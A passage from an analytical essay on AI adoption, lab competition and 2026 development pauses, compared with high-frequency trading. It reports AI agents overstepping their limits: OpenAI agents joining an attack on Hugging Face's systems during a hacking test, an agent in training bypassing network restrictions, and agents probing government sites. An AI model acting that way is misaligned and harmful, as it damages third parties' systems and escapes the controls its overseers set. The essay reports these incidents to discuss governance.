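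Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the faster forecasts in June 2026 by pointing to software, a field with few regulatory barriers. They think the evidence there is enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches some level of skill, and that better models alone will not overcome the resistance involved in deciding and delivering. In his July keynote, Narayanan allowed for a break in the trend, such as AI systems that improve themselves, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Vinsel (2026) went further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November talk to historians, and called AI adoption so normal that it is boring.

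The software evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on output, since releases rose much less than coding. It supports them less on adoption, which was very quick where programmers could choose their own tools. Market making was an exception to the lag in output because a market maker decided on a price and delivered a trade on the exchange, and both were already numbers, whereas a software company has to find out what its customers want.

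### Can a laboratory afford to stop?

If competition prevents firms from slowing down, the effect should be clearest in the laboratories that build the most capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A trading firm that gave up its microwave link alone would have faced the same problem of falling behind its rivals.

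The laboratories then paused anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

| Announced in 2026 | What stopped |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of the training that prepares its latest models for release; its largest planned training run of this kind waited until 28 August |
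| 31 August | Anthropic: outside tests of hacking skills, and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments |
| Late September | OpenAI: other training and testing of its most capable models with tools, until it has more safeguards |
| 28 September, in press reports | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The dates come from the two companies' posts, except those in the last two rows, which come from the Associated Press, the Press Trust of India and Reuters. The Press Trust of India attributed the September pause to an agent in training that bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, but the Associated Press attributed it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government sites.

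Competition therefore doesn't rule out short pauses. One reason may be that a laboratory loses less by coming second than a trading firm does. A trading message that arrives 10 microseconds late earns nothing, whereas a model released two weeks late still finds customers. OpenAI's responsibility also became clear quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI traced it to its own agents by 20 July, much sooner than regulators could explain the Flash Crash. A company has more reason to stop when it is clearly responsible for the harm, and would have less reason if the harm were gradual and spread over many users.

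The pauses are weak evidence that companies would hold back for longer. Rivals did not wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, a step either could take alone without losing much. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which no court can enforce.
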